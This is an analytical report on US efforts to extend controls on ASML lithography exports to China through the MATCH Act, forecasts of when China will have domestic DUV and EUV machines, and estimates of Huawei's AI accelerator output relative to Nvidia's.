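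According to ChinaTalk, the bill leaves open whether Cymer or Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers for machines that ASML may not service. The House replacement lists DUV light sources among the components that officials must consider controlling, so officials could stop those deliveries.

#### How it would press the allies

American officials would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. Under the House replacement, they would have 240 days either to certify that the allies had matched American controls or to give Congress a list of those that hadn't. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

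If an ally still refused, the United States would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the Dutch machines, using the foreign direct product rule or a zero threshold for American parts. Or it could restrict the American components it already controls. For instance, BIS could bar Cymer, which is in San Diego, from supplying light sources that would end up in China.

The waiting period would give Chinese buyers time to stock up. If they kept buying immersion machines at the 2024 rate of about 90 a year, they would add about 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. The bills require officials to report on measures against stockpiling, but only if the officials ask for the extension. ASML's limited output may restrain the buying more than the bills do.

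#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). After months without further progress, sponsors pushed in November to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed in early December. The bill had changed little, but it would now let toolmakers service restricted machines with American permission. The Hindustan Times article says allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House replacement. As of 4 December, Congress hadn't released the final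 text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

ChinaTalk says the act would make chip controls almost impossible for a future president to reverse. Whether that is true depends on the final text, because both House versions would expire after five years.

### The case for the bill and the objections

According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors argue roughly that China shouldn't be able to buy critical tools from America or America's allies if it can't make them itself. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out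 of the market.

Sponsors also want to treat toolmakers equally. This argument is stronger for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, than for ASML, which has no American rival in lithography. An equal rule would still matter for ASML because it has Japanese competitors. If only the Netherlands banned sales of immersion machines to China, Nikon could sell its own there.

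#### The Dutch objection: who decides

The Dutch government says export controls are a national decision. It called the bill's reach over ASML "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said openly in Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was "no leakage" from Europe, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*.

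Supporters of the bill can reply that the Netherlands has had several years to agree. ASML's $2.98 billion of sales to restricted companies in 2024 were legal under Dutch law, but they were the kind of trade that American controls were meant to prevent. The bill also starts with negotiation, and the Senate version describes an agreement as the best and most sustainable outcome.

The Dutch have the better argument about enforcement. Washington would need Dutch customs officers and ASML's service records to know where the machines are, and a resentful ally could help as little as possible. France has said all the EU's instruments remain available, which could include trade measures against the United States. A ban that ended cooperation on EUV would harm the United States more than stopping the NXT:1980i would help it, though the Dutch government has shown no sign of wanting to sell EUV machines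 to China.

#### ASML's objection: lost sales and a stronger rival

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. That revenue loss is too large to come from servicing alone, since 14–15% of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion is €4.6–4.9 billion, and outside estimates put its Chinese service revenue at $1–1.5 billion. Dassen was probably also counting lost machine sales.

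Public figures for ASML's dependence on China vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| China's share | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40% | 2024 | Revenue from machines | Hindustan Times |
| 36% | 2024 | All revenue | Select Committee |
| 59% | 2024 | Number of lithography machines | Select Committee |
| 33% | 2025 | Described as all revenue, probably machines only | IO+ |
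| 29.1% | 2025 | All revenue | Zhang |
| 19% | First nine months of 2026 | All revenue | Hindustan Times |
| about 20% | 2026, expected | All revenue | Zhang |

China's share of ASML's machine sales is much higher by number than by value because ASML can't sell it the expensive EUV machines. China's 2025 shares of total sales and machine sales are also consistent with each other. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, puts China at 29.1% of total sales, or about €9.5 billion. China's 33% share of the roughly €24.5 billion in machine sales that year is about €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion would be Chinese service revenue, which is close to the outside estimates.

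The fall to about 20% weakens ASML's financial objection. Its customers elsewhere want more machines than it can make, so it could probably sell many of the machines ordered by Chinese customers to someone else. Peter Wennink, its former chief executive, said that if China couldn't expand, companies would build the fabs in other countries, with little effect on demand by 2030. Service revenue is harder to replace because it comes from machines already in China.

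ASML also objects that the ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The Select Committee answers that China has pursued this goal since at least 2015 and may already be giving its toolmakers as much money as they can use. They would still benefit from more customers and production experience, however. A servicing ban could also give them access to ASML's machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited in the Hindustan Times article, expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. ASML would also know much less about what the fabs can do.

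#### China's objection: retaliation and ordinary chips

Chinese officials and commentators call the bill a violation of free trade that will hurt America's allies and leave China stronger. China also has ways to punish companies that comply. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. An ASML subsidiary that stopped servicing a Shanghai fab to comply with American law could therefore break Chinese law. China could also tighten its licences for the rare earths in ASML's machines.

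The bill's supporters can argue that giving in to such threats would invite more of them. That argument is a reason to build up stocks and second sources before the deadline, but doing so also takes time, and the bill sets no date by which allies should have them.

The ban would also reach far beyond AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. It could keep making them with its existing machines but would struggle to add capacity. The same applies to older kinds of memory, which are already expensive. Fabs in other countries could eventually fill the gap, but they would compete with makers of AI chips for the same immersion machines.

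A narrower bill could limit this damage by still allowing DUV sales to fabs that make only older chips, with inspections to check that the machines stay there. This is close to the case-by-case licensing the Dutch prefer. It would depend on China admitting inspectors and on officials spotting diversion early. Given the record of the NXT:1980i since 2023, the bill's sponsors have good reason to doubt that officials would spot it early.

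## How fast a denied country can build its own lithography

A ban on lithography machines holds back a rival only until the rival can build its own. China is the main test of how long that takes, because it is trying to replace both EUV and immersion DUV machines.

### The companies building DUV machines

China's oldest lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002. The government wanted it to build a dry 193 nm machine under the 863 Program, a state technology plan. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE fell well short, and the state tried again in 2008. SMEE's only steady sales have been of i-line machines, which use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp, and most of its customers use its machines for packaging. In the early 2010s it sold a machine with a 248 nm krypton fluoride (KrF) laser, but dropped it for lack of interest after earning about $50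 million.

Sources disagree about SMEE's best machine, the 90 nm SSA600. The AI Futures Project says it has had no commercial sales, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says SMEE was mass-producing it by May 2025. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* had heard that it worked so badly that Chinese fabs kept buying from ASML. The expert also says that for about ten years SMEE has kept promising a 28 nm machine within six months.

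SMEE's contracts are a better guide than its promises. In December 2025 it won a government order worth about $16 million for a KrF machine that aligns layers to within 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion machine. In November 2026, SMEE showed a new range of i-line and KrF machines and said its equipment had processed more than 10 million wafers, according to iXBT's *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026). One of ASML's best immersion machines, running at its rated 330 wafers an hour, could process that many in about four years.

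Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, has moved faster. Its parent company, SiCarrier, came out of Huawei. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which can print 28 nm chips without multipatterning. The newspaper compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which ASML began shipping in about 2009.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion lithography machines. A source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, Aishengna planned to make about five machines in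 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says it had delivered the first five by the end of July.

"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's output of five machines a year, when ASML makes about 130. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries limited Aishengna's output in 2026. The machines are only starting validation, in which a fab checks whether a machine can make good chips reliably.

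Claims of progress in this field have been exaggerated before. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese companies and local governments compete for recognition and funding by announcing breakthroughs. For example, Hangzhou's government promoted a machine called Xizhi that draws circuits with an electron beam. It can draw very fine lines, but it works point by point and is far too slow to mass-produce AI chips. The July reports seem more credible because they came from leaks, and Aishengna doesn't have a website. But nobody has published its machines' speed, alignment or yield.

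### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because they failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, September 2026) still described it the same way.

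The prototype's worst problem is its optics. Even the best EUV mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. If each mirror reflected 65% instead of 70%, less than half as much light would reach the wafer, and the machine would need a source more than twice as strong to work at the same speed.

Chinese light sources are still weaker than ASML's. Lin Nan, who once led light-source technology at ASML, heads a team that can turn 3.42% of a laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware says a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Another group, in Harbin, has reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the power of ASML's production sources.

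A Chinese startup called Langdao Silex has shown a 15-watt EUV light source that it says uses 90% domestic parts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialise the technology. The startup seems to have measured the light where the plasma emits it, before a mirror collects it, which would make its figure look too high next to ASML's early ones. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, and some of its next machines still had only about 11 watts in 2012.

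### The AI Futures forecast

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project and The Substrate published a joint forecast of when two kinds of Chinese lithography machines would be in large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. They used two methods. The industry method starts from the year China began developing a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to develop it. The product method matches China's current machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed from that point.

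| Forecast | Time it took elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry method, early | 30 years: Nikon's first research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry method, late | 27 years: ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product method, early | 8 years: ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
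| DUV, product method, late | 11 years: ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry method, early | 23 years: an American research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry method, late | 23 years, as above | Start of serious commercial work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product method, early | 12 years: ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
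| EUV, product method, late | 14 years: ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecasters conclude that the best starting estimates are the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They present these dates as base rates, to be adjusted for differences between China's position and ASML's.

Some of the choices behind the dates are debatable. The 2033 date for DUV is based on the time to the launch of a suitable machine, although the forecast is meant to cover large-scale use. Counting to TSMC's production instead gives 2036. The industry method uses SMEE to represent the whole Chinese industry, but Yuliangsheng, which began 20 years later, had the more advanced prototype.

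The comparison may also match the Shenzhen prototype to too late a stage of ASML's development. ASML's demonstration machines were printing test wafers by 2008, but ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If the 2001 prototype is the right match, the same method gives 2025 + 19 = 2044.

### What one company's history can support

ASML's history gives a reasonable central guess, but it provides almost no evidence of how far China might depart from it. The ranges in the forecast come from different choices of start and end dates, and all are calculated as if China moves at ASML's original pace. The next table applies other speeds to the product method.

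| China's speed compared with ASML's | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV | 5 nm-capable EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2041–2047 | 2049–2053 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

To produce EUV machines by 2032, China would therefore have to move about twice as fast as ASML did. A country copying an existing machine could move that fast, but anyone who predicts it needs to give reasons.

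ASML is also the only company that has produced a commercial EUV machine. Canon and Nikon gave up on EUV because of its complexity and cost, as Xataka's *ASML advierte* recounts. A forecast based on ASML alone leaves out the chance that a project never produces a commercial machine. China's government is less likely than a company to stop because of the expense, but it could still spend years on a design that doesn't work well enough.

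Other technologies could provide more examples, though none is very close. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from stolen designs. This favours an earlier date for China, although a lithography machine has to print thousands of wafers a day for years and a bomb has to work only once.

### Whether the July news changes the forecast

The forecasters expected Yuliangsheng to have a production machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027, followed by a long period of improvement. They never said China would be unable to make immersion machines until the 2030s, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the July reports as an embarrassment for their forecast, which was barely a month old.

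Aishengna may have reached that point a year early. If its 2026 machine matches ASML's 2009 machine, then at ASML's pace a better model, like the NXT:1980Di, would take six years and commercial 7 nm production would take nine. This would move the product method's estimate from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

Aishengna's machine can reportedly already reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but that doesn't show it can make 7 nm chips commercially. The NXT:1950i has the same aperture as the newer NXT:1980Di and prints equally fine lines in one exposure, but the NXT:1980Di is faster and aligns layers better. A fab might therefore make a few working 7 nm chips on the NXT:1950i but lose too many to produce them commercially.

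However, Chinese machines could increase AI chip production before any of them can print a 7 nm chip's finest layers. SMIC could use Aishengna's machines for car chips, or for the easier layers of advanced chips, freeing ASML machines for the hardest layers. The effect would be small with 25 domestic machines by the end of 2027, compared with more than 300 imported ones, but large at 100 a year. Domestic machines may therefore begin to weaken the ban several years before the forecast's milestone.

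The AI Futures Project advises watching whether fabs use Chinese machines on real wafers. Good yields at SMIC would be a reason to move the DUV forecast by much more than one year. The news is weak evidence about EUV.

### Other forecasts and their milestones

Many forecasts seem to disagree because they are about different events. Patel said in March 2026 that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but only a few, because it would still face what he called "production hell". By his account, ASML took five to seven years to move EUV from the laboratory into mass production.

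The September TrendForce article relays estimates from the bank UBS. Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* cites Frank Rohmund, head of the chip division at ASML's optics supplier Zeiss, who calls 15 years a reasonable assumption for EUV. Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, who thinks a single demonstration of EUV is possible but high-volume use is unlikely within ten years.

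| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, in TrendForce | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines | by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of 7 nm-capable immersion DUV | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government's goal, in Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
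| Patel | Working EUV machines, few in number | by 2030 |
| UBS, in TrendForce | Domestic EUV machines | unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn, in Lokmat Times | EUV machines fit for high-volume use | unlikely before 2036 |
| Rohmund, in Kyriasoglou and Engle | Domestic EUV machines | about 2041 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of 5 nm-capable EUV | 2037–2044 |

UBS predicts an earlier date for Chinese DUV than the AI Futures Project does, but it rates China's current abilities lower, comparing them with ASML's in about 2004. TSMC began 7 nm production 14 years after that, so the product method would give 2040 for China. UBS's forecast of many Chinese immersion machines by 2031 is compatible with that date if most of the machines print older chips.

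Patel guesses that China could make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, though he calls any such figure a shot in the dark. His 100 may include dry machines as well as immersion ones, because he compares it with the hundreds that ASML makes, which include both. If all 100 were immersion machines, Aishengna's output would have to grow by about 70% a year after 2027.

In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated that Chinese chipmaking is 10–15 years behind the leaders because it lacks EUV, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). He was not predicting when China would build its own EUV machine. The AI Futures Project reports that he gave the same range in 2024, so either the estimate is very rough or China hasn't gained on the leaders in two years. Fouquet and Rohmund know the machines better than almost anyone, but their shareholders would like to hear that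 competition is far away.

These dates give a rough idea of how long the bans might be effective. If China starts producing EUV machines at scale in 2037–2044, it will have gone 18–25 years without a substitute since the first blocked sale in 2019. A complete ban on immersion DUV would be effective for a much shorter time, about two to eight years, if it took effect soon, stockpiles lasted until the end of 2029, and Chinese substitutes arrived in 2032–2038. That period would be shorter still if cruder domestic machines freed up many imported ones.

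### What China can copy

ASML took two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full EUV prototype in 2010, then ten more to reach 5 nm production. A country that copied the design perfectly and halved the first stage would save only a year or two. To finish much sooner, China has to shorten the second stage, in which ASML made the machines more powerful and reliable and built more of them.

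Published research helps with both stages. ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and China can go straight to tin. China also knows that a sufficiently powerful source is possible, which ASML didn't know when its own source was stuck near 10 watts.

Experienced engineers can pass on what publications leave out. In 2019, China began recruiting chip experts abroad with signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Reuters reports that the Shenzhen project sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers and gave recruits false names to use at work. Reuters's sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without these engineers. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as the combination of money, blueprints and machines to inspect.

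The AI Futures Project says China has also obtained ASML's secrets illegally, citing several hacking attacks on the company and related institutions. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to work in Beijing with government support. European privacy law also limits how closely ASML can track its former employees.

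The Shenzhen team gets parts by taking apart old ASML machines and buying on the second-hand market, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity. Its prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus for each component they reassemble successfully.

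The state can pay for all this without expecting an early profit. Its main chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase and has named lithography as a target. AI could also help by writing some of the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine or simulating designs so that engineers need fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast. But AI does less to shorten the time engineers spend waiting for a mirror or a test wafer.

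China might also avoid copying ASML's light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100–150 metres in circumference. It might one day supply plenty of power, but it remains an academic project. A lithography machine using its light would also still need the mirrors.

### What China has to make for itself

Second-hand parts can supply one prototype but not a production line, because building twenty EUV machines a year would require twenty new sets of optics. Zeiss needs months to make each mirror, and neither it nor ASML's other core suppliers can sell EUV parts to a Chinese rival. Chinese institutes are developing their own mirrors, but they lack Zeiss's decades of commercial production experience.

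Even Aishengna's DUV machines depend on foreign suppliers. Patel says Chinese toolmakers have bought lenses and wafer stages from Japan, and a fully domestic machine would need Chinese versions of both. The machines also need photoresist, and *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist for immersion machines below 1%. If Japan stopped selling resist, even a fab full of Chinese machines would have very little of it.

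An EUV machine isn't ready until its slowest component is. TrendForce (2025) says EUV's light source, optics, masks and vacuum each took about ten years to approach readiness for mass production. China can work on all four at once, so these times needn't add up to forty years. But if each had an independent 70% chance of being ready by 2035, an invented figure, the chance that all four would be ready by then is only 24%. Progress on a single component, such as the light source, should therefore change a forecast less than headlines suggest.

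Toolmakers also need fabs to use their machines before the machines are good, because they need production data to improve them. Chinese fabs have been reluctant. In 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required fabs adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. A fab could in principle meet that target with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its lithography, so the article's claim that the rule guarantees customers for the new domestic lithography machines seems too strong. In 2025, domestic suppliers provided more than 40% of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese fabs bought but only 18% of the lithography machines, mostly for older chips and packaging.

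Chinese fabs may also be less helpful partners than the ones ASML worked with. TSMC, Intel and Samsung were at the frontier when they tested ASML's EUV machines. SMIC has less experience, and export controls on its other tools make testing harder. When a wafer comes out badly, SMIC's engineers may struggle to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

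Fouquet has warned that strangling China could create a competitor, and Rohmund says export restrictions accelerate Chinese innovation. Both work for companies that would like to sell more to China, but a ban does give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to help improve domestic machines.

Seventeen years before the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale to China, China founded SMEE to build domestic lithography machines. Its long-term science plan and Made in China 2025 also included lithography. These efforts achieved little while Chinese fabs could buy freely from ASML.

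Chinese toolmaking expanded much more after the United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna all appeared between 2021 and 2023. The share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic suppliers rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. The memory maker YMTC used to get about half of its equipment from American suppliers. Since the United States restricted it in 2022, it has been moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

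The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because China was also spending more on fabs, its engineers were gaining experience, and the government had set its own targets for domestic purchases. The controls slowed Chinese companies in other ways. Reuters' sources, who had inside knowledge of the EUV project, said restrictions had held back China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. Without foreign machines, a toolmaker has fewer to study, and its customers have fewer good tools for testing its products.

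Researchers could get better evidence by comparing fabs that lost access to foreign tools with similar fabs that didn't. If both groups switched to Chinese suppliers equally fast, state policy would be the likelier cause. If the restricted fabs switched much faster, the controls probably mattered. Researchers could also compare restricted and unrestricted types of tool, as long as the tools were about equally hard to build. The gap between etching and lithography can't show whether controls or state policy caused the switch, because both types of tool face controls and lithography tools are much harder to build.

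Purchases of Aishengna's machines could provide another test. If a fab chose them while it could still buy comparable machines from ASML, a current ban would not explain the choice. Even this test is imperfect, because the fab might be obeying the 50% rule or preparing for a ban it expects, such as the one in the MATCH Act.

The evidence so far suggests that controls did more to create customers for Chinese tools than to start the effort to build them. The controls probably sped up China's development of DUV tools, because that work depends heavily on fabs' cooperation. Their effect on EUV is harder to judge, since no Chinese fab could use an EUV machine yet. ASML CEO Fouquet told investors in October that losing access to the company's tools would give China "a lot more motivation" but leave it "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition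 Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

He would prefer to keep selling China older technology while staying well ahead. The DUV machines that ASML supplies there use a platform from 2015, and the company has developed eight generations since. These sales could keep domestic machines from getting the production experience they need in Chinese fabs, as they did before 2019. The approach would work less well now, because China has a rule that favours domestic equipment and a state company already building immersion machines, and its officials have no reason to trust that ASML's sales would continue.

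## What the controls have done to China's AI computing capacity

The controls were meant to leave China with less computing power for AI. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that the October 2022 rules had two targets because China planned to buy American AI chips for now and develop its own as soon as possible. Tool controls therefore achieve little if China can import, smuggle or rent the accelerators it can't make.

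Accelerators differ so much in computing power that counting them is misleading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do. The unit ignores memory, networking and software. Nvidia's software is much better than its Chinese rivals', so the comparisons below probably overstate how well Chinese chips perform.

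### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Somala, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's largest accelerator designer, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider, at 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

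Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million by calculating how many accelerators each of Huawei's memory supplies could support. The last column below splits the 880,000 H100e by counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100, which is Epoch AI's figure, and assigning the rest to the 910C.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
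| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 depends on foreign HBM. The older 910C, with roughly 0.8 times the performance of an H100, outperforms the 950, partly because it contains much more silicon.

Earlier forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei would make, but not its computing power relative to Nvidia's. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, made what it called very aggressive assumptions, under which Huawei would make 800,000 accelerators in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate at the time and is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Even on those assumptions, CFR put Huawei's computing power at only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025,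 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Other Chinese designers add to the total. AI Productivity's *Chinese Chip Firms Post Record Revenue as US Export Curbs Fuel Self-Sufficiency* reports that Cambricon plans to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, though it may ship fewer. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing output, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's.

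According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei equals about three and a half years of growth. This growth was faster in 2023, so Huawei's lag is probably a little shorter.

### Wafers and yield

SMIC's supply of 7 nm wafers is no longer the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC would have the capacity to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A rough calculation shows that Huawei needs little of this capacity, even with poor yields.

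Larger dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which gives

yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137 mm²)

The Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 mm², and the 950 uses two of about 400 mm². By this formula, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so it would yield about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason. Real yields may be better, because chipmakers can often switch off the defective part of a die and still sell it.

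Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 43,000 wafers at 50 working dies a wafer. That is 3,600 wafers a month, or only 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. Low yield still makes each accelerator expensive. According to an Asia Society commentary, SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of its yield.

Huawei also obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through an intermediary in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and many of the 910C's dies came from those wafers. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up the last of its foreign stock in 2026.

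The lack of EUV does more to limit the power of each chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's first chip that should come close to Nvidia's B200 is due in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

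Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But data travelling between distant chips in the Huawei system passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows the system down.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the tightest limit today. Before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so in the earlier model of how long a control lasts, L for HBM would be between one and two years. S depends mainly on CXMT.

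CXMT was devoting only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects this to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much. Quality is also a problem, since CXMT is three to four years behind the leading memory makers, according to CEIAS.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. It treats the gap as the product of two factors.

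| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power for each gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory makers would close most of the gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in two years, but the total gap would only halve because Nvidia's chips would improve much faster than Huawei's. By then, the controls on chipmaking tools would matter more than the HBM ban because they keep Huawei on an older process node.

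The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out accelerators without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. If Huawei made as many Ascend 950PRs in 2028 as it does this year (750,000), they would add almost 40% to the million H100e. Smuggled HBM would add more, but to reach even 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028, Huawei would have to smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, which would cost over $40 billion.

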